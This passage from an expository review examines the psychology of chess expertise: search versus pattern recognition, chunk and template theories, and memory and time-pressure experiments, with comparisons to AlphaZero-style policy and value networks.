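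De Groot compared grandmasters with weaker experts, not with novices. Three of his five experts had been champions of the Amsterdam chess federation, and Chassy and Gobet, in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (2011), place players of this class about 600 Elo points above the average competitive player. In *Expert and "Novice" Problem Solving Strategies in Chess* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet showed that researchers had widely misquoted the result as a finding that experts and novices search alike. They also gave de Groot's problem to actual novices, who searched clearly differently from skilled players.

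Even for grandmasters and experts, the evidence that they search equally is weak. Each group had five players, and counts varied widely from player to player, so grandmasters could plausibly consider anywhere from 27 fewer positions than experts to 35 more, on average. Holding also objected that the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The two masters whose transcripts Gobet could use considered 93 positions on average, far more than either group in the table.

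### A larger sample

In 1986 Gobet gave position A to 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels, and recorded them on tape. The masters, rated 2200 to 2450, were weaker than de Groot's grandmasters, but the sample also included much weaker players than de Groot's did, down to class B players rated 1600 to 1800.

| Position A | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the chosen move (5 = winning) | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
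| Minutes taken | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| Minutes of orientation | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Positions considered | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Deepest line, in plies | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Average depth, in plies | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Different first moves | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

Average depth rose with skill, by about 0.6 plies for every 200 rating points. Neil Charness had found a similar increase, 0.5 plies, in 1981 among players no stronger than expert. The number of positions and the deepest line did not differ reliably between the groups.

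Masters and class A players considered almost the same number of positions, but the masters spread them over half as many first moves. The masters therefore considered about 18 positions per first move, compared with 9 for class A players. One would expect this if intuition narrows the search as a policy network does.

The deepest search was by a class A player, below master level, who followed one line for 23 plies. The longest line from any master was 14 plies. Gobet suggests that the class A player didn't know when to stop, perhaps because he couldn't judge the positions he was imagining until he reached a very simple endgame. A better sense of which positions are good, the human counterpart of a value network, would have let him stop sooner.

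Gobet also asked how far the amount of search could explain differences in move quality. Rating alone explained 29% of the variation. After he controlled for search depth and number of positions, rating still explained nearly 18%, so stronger players had some advantage that these measures didn't capture. Gobet thinks pattern recognition is probably part of it. But spoken reports are an imprecise measure of search, so some of the remaining 18% may reflect search that players did but didn't mention.

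### Harder positions

Position A is a poor test of how far masters can calculate. Gobet points out that a player who judges the resulting positions correctly needs to look no more than nine plies ahead to see that White is winning. Even a player who could look 25 plies ahead would therefore have no reason to do so here.

Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive Expert Decision Making*, used complex positions instead. They found that stronger players searched deeper, faster and more widely through the possible continuations, and that the figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times as high as in earlier studies. Campitelli (2003), in *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise*, his doctoral thesis, gives detailed results for one player at each of four levels. Each had up to 30 minutes for de Groot's position C, a composed endgame and a difficult position from a grandmaster game. These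 are the averages per problem:

| | Grandmaster | International master | Expert | Class B player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 2550 | 2500 | 2100 | 1750 |
| Positions considered | 370 | 405 | 153 | 88 |
| Positions per minute | 12.3 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Deepest line, in plies | 25.0 | 23.7 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| Average depth, in plies | 13.8 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 2.8 |

(The class B player's averages cover only two problems, because of a technical fault.)

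De Groot's grandmasters had considered 35 positions on average. Some of the increase is repetition, but the grandmaster's 370 positions still include 182 distinct ones, which is a lot of search. In the third problem he followed one line for 39 plies. The international master considered 456 positions in that problem, all of them after the same first move, which was the right one. The expert tried six first moves, considered 128 positions and chose badly. The international master had apparently settled on his first move by intuition almost at once, but he still used the full half hour to check it.

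Four players are far too few to establish how depth grows with rating. Difficulty can't fully explain the higher figures, because de Groot had also used position C. Starting from it, Euwe considered 25 positions in 7 minutes and the grandmaster Savielly Tartakower considered 45 in 15 minutes, while Campitelli's grandmaster considered 310 in 30 minutes.

Effort probably explains much of this. De Groot admitted that his grandmasters did not find the task challenging enough to concentrate on it for more than five or ten minutes. Alekhine ended one session by naming the move he would play if he were short of time, which implied that he would have worked harder in a serious game. Campitelli's players also knew that the other two problems each had a unique solution, which gave them a reason to keep looking. Campitelli's thesis warns against relying too much on de Groot's numbers.

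In *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), Connors, Burns and Campitelli studied a larger group of very strong players. They asked six grandmasters, five international masters, six experts and five class A players to think aloud about two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the experts and class A players, and both the stronger and the weaker players searched much faster than those in earlier studies. Connors and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their results supported de Groot's overall view. A player could generate moves quickly either by recognising them or by being good at calculation, so speed alone can't distinguish the two.

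Differences in the players' range of skill and the difficulty of the positions can explain most of the conflicting results. Studies that include average players find that stronger players search more, but a comparison of grandmasters with experts can easily miss this difference. Players search deeply when positions are hard and they have plenty of time, but not when positions are easier. In tactical problems with a ten-minute limit, for example, Pertti Saariluoma found that masters considered 52 positions on average, but that an international master and a grandmaster considered only 23. Campitelli and Gobet conclude that skilled players rely on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when the position requires it and they have enough time. On this view, practice gives players a good first answer, but they can still search and sometimes need to.

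### What speech leaves out

Talking is slower than thinking, so the rate at which players report positions probably understates how fast they think. De Groot's grandmasters reported a position about every 17 seconds, and Campitelli's about every 5. If strong players calculate faster than they can talk, their transcripts will leave out more than those of weaker players, which would make the groups look more alike than they are. A count of positions also partly measures talkativeness. The most talkative of de Groot's players produced more than twice as many lines of transcript per minute as the quietest.

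Players have even less to report when they recognize a move. A player who sees at once that a bishop belongs on a certain square can name the square but may be unable to say how the idea came to mind. Campitelli gave his four players 49 complex problems with about ten seconds for each. The grandmaster found the right first move in 23 of them, the international master in 18, the expert in 4 and the class B player in 2. This gap between strong and weak players is much larger than the one in de Groot's counts of positions, and the players had hardly any time to talk during the task.

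De Groot thought that ordinary thinking aloud captured deliberate calculation better than perception, so in eight sessions he had players look at the position in silence for 10 or 15 seconds, then stopped them and asked what they had noticed. He also observed that players tended to fall silent between lines of analysis, when their eyes wandered over the board and new ideas seemed to form. The transcripts therefore contain the least detail about the moments when players may rely most on intuition.

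Another weakness of his method is that De Groot classified the statements largely by his own judgement, as he acknowledged. He also presented the study as a source of theories rather than a test of them.

### Holding's case for search

Holding believed that psychologists had drawn the wrong lesson from de Groot. In a 1985 book and a 1992 article, he proposed SEEK ("search, evaluation, knowledge"), the theory that chess skill rests on search, evaluation of the positions that search reaches, and general knowledge of the game. In the rival chunking theory of William Chase and Herbert Simon, a master has stored tens of thousands of chunks, familiar groups of pieces that memory treats as single units, and many of these chunks call to mind a promising move.

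Holding objected that recognising patterns on the board could at best suggest the first move, and so could not explain how players look ahead. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (1998), Gobet and Simon replied that he had misread the theory. Chase and Simon had written that a player who imagines a move recognises new patterns in the resulting position, which suggest further moves. AlphaZero's policy network similarly suggests moves at every new position in the search tree.

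He also pointed out that most of the chunks Chase and Simon had found consisted of pawns, which seem to suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon answered that players can judge from the pawns where the other pieces belong. A knight, for example, is often well placed in front of an isolated enemy pawn. They conceded that chunks in the original theory were too small and were stored in memory too slowly, and they revised the theory.

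A 1982 experiment by Holding and Robert Reynolds is harder to dismiss. They briefly showed random positions to players ranging from novices to experts. The stronger players remembered the positions no better than the weaker ones, but they searched for the best move more effectively. Gobet and Simon reply, correctly, that a memory test on the starting position doesn't measure recognition of patterns that appear later in the search. A few exchanges can turn a strange position into a familiar one. But if skill depended entirely on recognising the position on the board, the stronger players should have lost their advantage, and they kept at least some of it. The sample included no masters, who know the most patterns and so would have had the most to lose when the positions were random.

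SEEK is also incomplete, as Gobet and Simon complain, because Holding never explained how a player who considers four moves out of 56 picks those four. "General knowledge" is too vague to predict which moves a player will look at, or how quickly.

Gobet's revised theory is more definite about search depth, but evidence about depth can hardly refute it, because the theory allows depth to rise or fall as players improve. Stored moves let a player look further ahead, while stored judgements let the player stop sooner. Gobet argues that if players learn the moves first and the judgements later, depth should rise with skill and then fall, as it did in Saariluoma's study. The Swiss masters searched deeper than all the weaker players, and Gobet suggests that they were not yet strong enough for their depth to start falling.

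## Memory experiments and the theory of chunks

Most of the evidence for chunks comes from tests of memory, beginning with one of de Groot's. He gave players 2 to 15 seconds to look at a position from a master game they did not know, then took it away and asked them to rebuild it on another board. Gobet (1998) reports in *Expert Memory* that de Groot's grandmaster put 93% of the pieces on the right squares after looking for 5 seconds or less. The weakest player, of about Class A strength, barely reached 50%.

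De Groot thought that masters take in a position as a few large "complexes" rather than as separate pieces. But he had no objective way to tell where one complex ended and the next began.

### Chase and Simon's experiment

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, found a way to measure chunk boundaries. They tested a master, a Class A player and a beginner on middlegame positions with 24 to 26 pieces and endgame positions with 12 to 15, all from games between advanced players. They also made random positions by scattering the pieces from real positions over the board.

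Each player did two tasks. In the copying task, the position stayed in view on one board while the player rebuilt it on another, glancing back as often as needed. In the recall task, the player saw the position for 5 seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Chase and Simon filmed both tasks and measured the time between placing one piece and the next to a tenth of a second.

After one look at a middlegame position, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the Class A player 8 and the beginner 4. In endgames the figures were about 8, 7 and 4. When the pieces were arranged randomly, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Skill made no difference on these random boards, so the master did not simply have a better memory.

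The master complained about positions taken from the middle of an exchange. On nine quieter positions from a puzzle book, the three players' scores rose to 81%, 49% and 33%. The master recognised four of the nine, always within a second, but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83% against 79%). Remembering whole positions, as in Shannon's dictionary, could not explain the master's advantage.

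To find the chunks, Chase and Simon assumed that a player copying a position picks up one chunk per glance. Players seldom paused for more than 2 seconds between placing pieces from the same glance, while gaps that included a look back at the original averaged about 3 seconds. The recall task has no glances to count, so Chase and Simon treated a pause of more than 2 seconds as the start of a new chunk.

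They checked this rule by looking at how successive pieces were related. Neighbouring pawns on the same rank made up about 22% of the pairs that players placed within 2 seconds of each other in the recall task, but only 1% of the pairs with a longer pause, which is about what random picking would give. Pieces that defended each other or stood side by side also tended to follow each other quickly. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour.

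Chase and Simon estimated the size of a chunk from the number of pieces a master can remember, which is 20 or more. Short-term memory, which holds what a person has just taken in, has room for only about five chunks, so a master who remembers 20 pieces stores about four per chunk, and one who remembers 25 stores about five. A beginner who stored one piece per chunk would remember five pieces, close to the four that the beginner in the experiment remembered.

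The chunks Chase and Simon measured were smaller than this, averaging 2.5 pieces for the master in the recall task, 2.1 for the Class A player and 1.9 for the beginner. The master also recalled more chunks per middlegame (7.7, against 5.7 and 5.3), although according to the theory only their size should grow with skill. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures, or work out where some of the pieces ought to be.

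### From recognising a pattern to choosing a move

Chase and Simon wanted to explain chess skill as well as chess memory, and in a second publication from 1973 they described how chunks suggest moves. In Gobet's summary, a pattern on the board automatically activates a chunk that suggests a move, and the player holds that move in short-term memory and examines it by searching. For example, a gap in the pawns in front of a castled king might suggest moving a rook to the open file.

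*Perception in Chess* also explains how players acquire this ability. Years of practice replace "slow, conscious deductive reasoning" with "fast, unconscious perceptual processing". Chase and Simon add that a master who claims to "see" the right move is using the word correctly. Of the early accounts of chess skill, this one is the closest to amortized search, and it came 44 years before expert iteration.

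The experiment did not test this idea, because it measured recall and did not ask the players to choose a move. The players did not know whose turn it was, so they could not have said which move was best. The experiment also could not show slow reasoning turning into perception, because it compared three players at fixed levels of skill.

Neil Charness tested the same player twice, nine years apart. In between, the player's rating rose from about 1600 to a little over 2400. In the second test, the player chose moves faster and considered fewer first moves, but searched no deeper. His chunks had also grown larger. These results fit amortization, though they come from only one player. His recall score was already nearly perfect when he was rated 1600, so it had little room to rise as his rating improved by 800 points.

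Programs also test whether chunks can be used to choose moves. In 1994 Gobet and Peter Jansen built a program that recognises chunks and uses them to propose moves. Gobet and Waters report in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory* that it plays only weak chess. The evidence that chunks lead to good moves is therefore much weaker than the evidence for chunks themselves. The program's weak play does not refute the theory, which does not require masters to play without searching.

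### Where the figure of 50,000 comes from

The usual estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks comes from MAPP, a computer simulation that Simon and Gilmartin published in 1973. MAPP kept its patterns in a discrimination net, a branching series of tests on features of the board, such as whether a white pawn is on g2. Each path through the tests led to a stored pattern. When MAPP recognised a pattern, it put a pointer to it in a small short-term memory and later rebuilt the position from these pointers.

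MAPP recalled positions better than a Class A player but not as well as a master. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its results and estimated that a grandmaster's recall would require between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Simon and Chase noted that a competent English speaker knows about as many words, and thought that learning so many patterns would take at least ten years.

The estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude. In later simulations, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so each doubling of the store added the same amount to the score. A small error in a recall score therefore produces a large error in the estimated number of chunks. When Gobet and Waters matched simulated stores to human players, about 15,000 chunks fitted a group of masters and experts, while matching grandmasters required 300,000, the largest store in the simulations.

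Chunking theory assumes that forming a new chunk takes about 8 seconds. At that rate, a player would learn 50,000 chunks in 111 hours, far less than a master's ten years of practice. Gobet explains the difference by arguing that players must also learn moves, plans and the links between these and the chunks. If so, most of a master's practice goes into knowledge that a recall test does not measure.

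Holding, who criticised chunking theory and stressed search, thought that 2,500 chunks might be enough, because a player would need far fewer if one chunk could represent the same arrangement in either colour and anywhere on the board.

### Reflected and rearranged boards

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested Holding's suggestion by showing 25 players positions for 5 seconds each. Some positions were normal, and others were reflected from top to bottom (which swapped the colours), from left to right, or both ways. Reflection preserves every attack and defence, so if chunks recorded only these relations, players should have recalled all the positions equally well.

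| Pieces recalled correctly | Masters | Experts | Class A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, or colours swapped | 77.3% | 49.7% | 34.5% |
| Reflected left to right, with or without colours swapped | 62.9% | 38.6% | 27.5% |

Swapping the colours alone made no reliable difference, but reflecting the board from left to right lowered recall by about 10 percentage points. In a simulation that tied every chunk to particular squares, recall fell by about 11 points. The reflection matters more because kings usually castle on the same side of the board, so reflecting a position puts the king and the pawns around it on less familiar squares. None of the players seemed to notice the changes.

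Gobet and Simon concluded that 50,000 chunks was not an excessive estimate. Their results undermine the main argument for a much smaller number, but cannot establish 50,000 as the right one. Gobet and Simon also allow that players may have some general patterns as well as those tied to particular squares.

When the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma swapped two diagonally opposite quarters of a chess position, players remembered the unmoved quarters well but the moved ones worse than random positions. He then built boards from quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its original place. Players recalled these almost as well as real positions. A player can therefore remember a position very well without any experience of what to do in it, which is a good reason not to treat recall as a measure of judgement.

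### A small advantage on random boards

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, found that masters keep some of their advantage on random boards, although psychology textbooks often say they lose all of it. In 12 of the 13 experiments compared, the strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest. If skill made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The exception was the 1973 experiment, in which the beginner placed about three pieces, the Class A player 2.5 and the master two.

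Stronger players recall about one extra piece from random positions for every 400 Elo points, compared with five from real positions. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect such a small difference on their own.

Chunking theory can explain why stronger players recall random positions better, and arguably should have predicted it. Random placement sometimes produces a familiar pattern, and a player who knows more patterns is more likely to recognise one. Simulations with larger stores of chunks also recalled random positions better. Guessing is a less likely explanation, because the strongest players did not put more pieces on wrong squares.

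### Larger chunks with slots

Other results were harder for the original theory to explain. In 1976 Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position, and gave some of them another task in the meantime. If short-term memory had been holding the chunks, the other task should have erased most of them, but recall fell by only 6 to 8%. In other experiments, players who saw several positions in a row could still rebuild four or five of them with reasonable accuracy.

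Gobet and Simon developed template theory to account for these results. A template is a large chunk with slots for details that vary between positions of the same type. Its fixed core contains about a dozen pieces. The slots can hold the location of another piece or a smaller chunk, as well as plans and possible moves. For example, a master might recognise a position as a familiar line of the Caro-Kann Defence, an opening for Black, and then fill in the details of this particular game. Filling a slot takes less than a second, compared with about 8 seconds to form a new chunk. The player then has to remember only one template for each board.

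Template theory predicts that masters should use only a few chunks, some of them very large. Gobet and Clarkson tested this in *Chunks in expert memory* by repeating the 1973 tasks with four masters, four Class B players and four novices. Everyone used both a physical chess set and a computer. Recall was equally accurate on both, but the masters' largest chunk in a real position averaged 14.8 pieces on the computer and only 7.5 with physical pieces. The masters used 4.5 chunks per position with physical pieces, while no group used as many as three on the computer.

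Gobet and Clarkson think the size of the hand explains the difference. A player can pick up only four or five pieces at once, and reaching for more creates a pause that looks like the end of a chunk. If they are right, the 1973 experiment divided the master's chunks into smaller ones and overestimated their number.

The computer figures are not an accurate measure either. The novices' largest chunks averaged 6.3 pieces, even though they placed only about four pieces per board correctly. The two-second rule evidently counts pieces that were placed quickly but wrongly, as well as those that were remembered. This affects the masters' figures less, because they placed about 70% of the pieces correctly.

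### Two rival accounts

In 1995, Ericsson and Kintsch proposed the theory of long-term working memory, in which experts learn to store new information directly in long-term memory using a "retrieval structure", a framework for storing and finding facts. For chess, this would be a mental board with 64 squares. The best evidence comes from a single player who memorised a 40-move game without seeing the board, taking 2 seconds per move. He could then say what stood on any square in about 2 seconds, and was right more than 95% of the time.

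A mental board of this kind should work for any arrangement of pieces, but masters do badly on random ones. They place about 5.5 pieces correctly after 5 seconds and only about 17 of 26 after a minute. A looser version of the theory, in which players store whole patterns in the structure, fits these results better, but it explains them mostly by pattern recognition, as chunking theory does. Gobet, who makes this criticism, helped develop template theory and judges it the best of the four theories he compares, but the low scores on random boards count against a 64-square mental board whichever theory one prefers.

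Vicente and Wang's constraint attunement hypothesis (1998) explains experts' recall advantage by the structure of the material. Positions from real games obey many constraints, from the rules of the game to the players' strategies. Experts know these constraints, so they have fewer arrangements to consider. Their advantage should therefore grow with the amount of constraint and disappear when there is none. The hypothesis predicts how much experts will recall but does not describe the memory processes they use.

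Ordinary random boards still have some constraint, because they keep the pieces of a real game and change only their squares. Vicente and Wang therefore suggested choosing the pieces at random too. The resulting boards can have three black knights or no king. Here their hypothesis predicts no advantage for experts, while template theory predicts a small one. Gobet and Waters ran the test with 36 players:

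| Pieces recalled correctly | Real positions | Random squares | Random pieces and squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 83.7% | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| Masters and experts | 61.3% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Class A and B | 55.1% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Class C and D | 40.1% | 12.3% | 12.0% |

After adjusting for age and visual memory, Gobet and Waters found that players 800 Elo points stronger recalled about 1.25 more pieces on the completely random boards. Template theory's simulation had predicted about 1.5. This result counts against constraint attunement, but the effect is tiny, and the grandmasters recalled less than the masters and experts. The effect also may not come from chunks, since Gobet and Waters acknowledge that stronger players might simply identify the symbols for the pieces faster.

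The simulation also greatly overestimated recall on boards where only a third of the pieces were random. It predicted that grandmasters would recall 53%, but they recalled 28%. Some players said they had given up on the whole board and concentrated on a small part of it, which may explain the difference.

### Chunk stores and policy networks

A chunk store and a policy network both hold the results of past experience in a form that is quick to use. The simulated chunk stores learned which arrangements of pieces recur in master games. They did not search or learn which moves were good, so they did not amortize search. By contrast, a policy network learns which moves were favored by the search used to train it. In chunking theory, the equivalent knowledge is in the links between chunks and moves, which the recall experiments did not measure.

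A chunk store and a policy network should also behave differently in unfamiliar positions. If no chunk matches the board, the store returns nothing, and the player has to search. A policy network returns a full set of probabilities even for a position unlike its training data, and those probabilities may not show that the position is unfamiliar. Human recall declines gradually as positions become less familiar. When Saariluoma read out games made of random legal moves, masters knew where almost all the pieces were after 15 moves but only 60% of them after 25. For real games, the figure stayed close to 90%.

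If neither side can castle, reflecting a chess position from left to right also reflects the best move and changes nothing else. Pure calculation would work equally well on both versions, but chunks tied to particular squares would match the reflected version less often. A policy network's performance on reflected positions should depend on its design and training. AlphaZero receives the board from the point of view of the player to move, so swapping the colours barely changes its input. But its training did not include reflected copies of chess positions, so it may well choose worse moves in reflected positions.

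Shifting a pattern to another part of the board should affect chunks and policy networks differently. A chunk tied to particular squares no longer matches. Many policy networks, including AlphaZero's, use convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detectors everywhere on the board, so the early layers can respond to the shifted pattern much as before. Later layers still need to take its location into account. In an example from Gobet and Simon, a bishop on e3 with a pawn behind it on d2 controls nine squares on an otherwise empty board. If the same pattern is shifted so that the bishop is on h7 and the pawn on g6, the bishop controls only one.

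| Change to the position | Recall by players | Expected match with chunks tied to squares | Expected quality of a policy network's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours swapped | Almost unchanged | Slightly worse | Almost unchanged if the input is from the mover's point of view |
| Reflected left to right | About 10 percentage points lower | Worse | Probably worse, unless training included reflections |
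| Part of the board shifted | Very poor for the shifted part | Poor for the shifted part | Some transfer in a convolutional network |
| Random | Very poor, with a small advantage for strong players | A few accidental matches | Unreliable |

The last column contains predictions based on how such networks work, not experimental results. The predictions concern move quality, while the human results concern memory, so a direct comparison would require players to choose moves on reflected boards. The closest human evidence is Holding and Reynolds's experiment, in which stronger players kept some of their advantage when choosing moves in random positions.

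## Experiments on thinking time, mental load and familiar answers

Recall tests show what players have stored in memory, but not how much they rely on it to choose moves. To find out, psychologists have tried to prevent search and measure how well players still play, either by giving them less time or by occupying their working memory with a second task. If masters choose moves mostly by recognition, which takes about a second, neither change should make them play much worse. Players who have to work out their moves should be affected more.

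Other experiments give players plenty of time but show them positions in which the familiar move is not the best one. If skill is amortized search, skilled players should make mistakes in these positions.

### Less time for grandmasters

In an early study from 1988, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall had two grandmasters rate moves from speed chess and from normal games. The speed chess moves were rated only slightly worse. But Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, relays the criticism that even in normal games the ratings failed to distinguish masters from Class B players, who are about 600 Elo points weaker. A measure that doesn't detect such a large gap could easily fail to detect the effect of less thinking time.

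Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of recognition processes and look-ahead search*, instead used results from matches in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played national teams, facing between four and eight strong players at once. If he divided his time evenly, he had between a quarter and an eighth of the usual time per move. He still performed only slightly below his tournament rating, and they concluded that recognition matters much more than looking ahead at this level. Gobet later included four more matches and reported a median performance of 2682. Kasparov's official rating in the late 1980s was between 2700 and 2800, so his median performance was up to about 100 points lower. The median is a rough guide, because the middle half of his results spread over about 200 points.

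In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst tried to measure the loss more objectively. They took games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where leading grandmasters played both rapid games and blindfold games, in which they could not see the position. They compared these with slower classical games between the same players. Using a chess program, they counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice.

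| | Classical | Rapid | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per move | About 3 minutes | Under 30 seconds | About the same as rapid |
| Blunders per 1,000 moves | 5.02 | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| Moves per blunder | 199 | 146 | 131 |

Players blundered less often in classical games than in rapid or blindfold games, and the difference between rapid and blindfold games was not statistically reliable. Chabris and Hearst called this loss of quality "definite and substantial" and took it as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had suggested.

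Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Players had less than a sixth of the time, yet blunders rose by only 36.5%, or by fewer than two in every thousand moves. He argued that such a cut in time should have harmed play far more if search were the key to skill. He also objected that counting blunders catches only gross tactical mistakes, while top players more often lose through an accumulation of small errors. The statistical test also did not allow for the possibility that a few players made most of the blunders.

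Neither side had worked out how much a player who relied entirely on search would lose, and Gobet concedes that without a quantitative prediction nobody can say whether the loss is large. It may be small even for such a player, because a game tree grows exponentially and a sixfold cut in the number of positions therefore reduces search depth only slightly. A player who considers three moves at every turn would lose fewer than two plies. In the Hex experiments by Anthony and colleagues, doubling the simulations of a plain tree search with no trained network added only about 42 Elo points. If every doubling adds the same amount, a sixfold cut would lower such a program's rating by about 110 points, roughly what Kasparov lost. Although Hex is a different game and nobody plays chess by random playouts, a program with no store of patterns might well have passed the test that Gobet and Simon set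 for Kasparov.

In chunking theory, a shorter time limit reduces pattern recognition as well as search. Players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine, so a player who looks at fewer positions recognises fewer patterns. Gobet uses this point to defend the theory, since it allows for some loss in the quality of play under time pressure. It also makes the theory harder to test by limiting players' time.

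### What blitz results measure

In blitz chess, each player has about five minutes for the whole game, or 7.5 seconds per move over 40 moves. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, compared results from three samples of blitz tournaments with players' ordinary ratings. Blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variance in ratings, a correlation of about 0.9, although players had less than 5% of the normal time. The data also supported Burns's predictions that limiting search would narrow the gaps between players, and that this would happen less among the strongest. According to Innovations Report's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger*, blitz and normal rankings matched most closely among higher-ranked players.

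Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well under shorter time limits, both in games on a chess server and in world championship matches. They inferred that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

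Both findings can be true. Suppose that blitz halves every gap in strength, so that players who are 400 points apart in normal chess play as if they were 200 points apart. The stronger player's expected score then falls from 91% to 76%, and ratings predict results less well. But the correlation between blitz strength and normal strength is still perfect, because every gap has shrunk by the same proportion. Burns's correlation therefore shows that largely the same people are good at both kinds of chess, but not how much of their advantage they keep in blitz.

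Neither result shows how players choose their moves, since fast calculation alone could also produce a high correlation. Fast games also have more accidents, such as a slip of the hand or a player running out of time in a winning position. These accidents make the outcomes of games less predictable even if having less time to think doesn't affect which moves players choose.

The reasoning behind these studies also assumes that blitz leaves no time to calculate. Chang and Lane (2016) disputed this in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess*. As they explain in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (2018), players make most moves very quickly and spend much longer on the key ones. For example, a player with five minutes for 40 moves who spends 3 seconds on each of 30 moves has 21 seconds for each of the other ten. Chang and Lane also found that stronger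 players calculated more, and better, than weaker ones. They think players probably ration their time in the same way in simultaneous matches. If so, Kasparov may have had very little time for most of his moves and much more for the few that decided the game.

### What players gain by thinking longer

Comparing a player's first idea with the move finally chosen avoids some of these problems, since both come from the same person in the same position. Moxley and colleagues did this in 2012, using a chess program to score both moves in tactical problems with a clear best answer. Experts and weaker players both improved on their first move by deliberating, on easy problems as well as hard ones. Experts therefore gained from search even where one might expect them to see the answer immediately. Tactical problems tend to reward calculation, however, so the gain may be smaller in an ordinary position.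 *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) compared fast and considered choices in both tactical and strategic positions. Weaker players had more trouble with the tactical ones, especially under time pressure.

*Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues) found that strong players gained less from extra time than weak ones. The study examined two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times on Lichess. In one, a program that looks only one ply ahead picks the best move, so further thought can't improve on it. In the other, a deeper search finds a move that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players' moves in this second position improved as the time limit became longer, then levelled off. Weaker players improved drastically. Stronger players improved too, but already chose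 quite good moves at the fastest speed.

Recognition predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from only two positions. Although the researchers left out the first 30 plies of each game to avoid memorised openings, strong players may still know a position that turns up thousands of times. Storing its answer would be closer to Shannon's dictionary than to learned judgement.

Extra time probably also helps more when a player has little to begin with. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes a study in which time pressure had almost no effect on error rates until players had less than 10 seconds for a move. In the simpler game four-in-a-row, players with more time looked further ahead but didn't play any better.

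The economists Uwe Sunde and Dainis Zegners and a colleague analysed more than 215,000 moves by professional chess players and found that faster moves were consistently better, Silicon Canals reports. This is probably because players move quickly when the move is obvious and slow down when the position is harder, so the comparison doesn't show that thinking longer makes moves worse.

### When players stop to think

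If players do save their time for hard positions, they need some way to tell that a first idea is unreliable before they have checked it. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, looked for this ability in 12.5 million Lichess games. For each position, they estimated how much a player could gain by searching. They ran the chess engine Stockfish at depth 1 and at depth 15, and compared the moves it chose:

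$$\Delta U = U(m_{15}) - U(m_1)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_{15}$ are the moves chosen after the shallow and the deep search, and $U$ is the deep search's estimate of the probability of winning after a move. If both searches lead to the same move, the benefit is zero.

Players thought longer when the benefit was larger. As the benefit went from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move rose by about 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games and about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games. The relationship was stronger among higher-rated players, although Russek and colleagues describe the difference as modest. Because the shallow search, depth-1 Stockfish, might resemble the first ideas of strong players more than those of weak ones, they also replaced it with a model that imitates weaker human players. This result remained.

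A player can't know the true benefit of a search without doing it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, which treats the value of each move as uncertain. It is high when several moves might turn out to be best, even if the first choice proves right. This measure predicted thinking time better than the true benefit did, and it still predicted thinking time where the true benefit was zero. So a player who thinks for a minute and then plays the original move hasn't necessarily wasted the time.

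The researchers also measured how much using up time reduced a player's chance of winning, by counting how often players won from similar positions with different amounts of time left. Each additional second of thought reduced the chance more than the last, and the reduction was larger when the clock was low. A player who weighed this loss correctly would think longer as the benefit of thinking grew, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Real players did the same on average, though they reacted less to the time left on their own clock than they should have.

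The study doesn't establish how players judge when to think. They may have learned which positions are dangerous, or they may start calculating and continue if the results look unclear. More simply, positions where thinking has a high benefit may also offer more plausible moves, and people take longer to choose when they have more options. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but point out that it wouldn't explain why players also adjust to the time limit. Whatever the mechanism, skilled players seem to have a rough idea of when to distrust their first move and their sense of who is winning, even though both are usually good.

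### A second task for working memory

Time limits constrain everything a player does. A second task during play can be more selective, because psychologists can choose one that competes for a particular part of working memory, the system that holds and manipulates information for a few seconds. Following a chain of imagined moves should depend heavily on working memory, and recognising a pattern much less.

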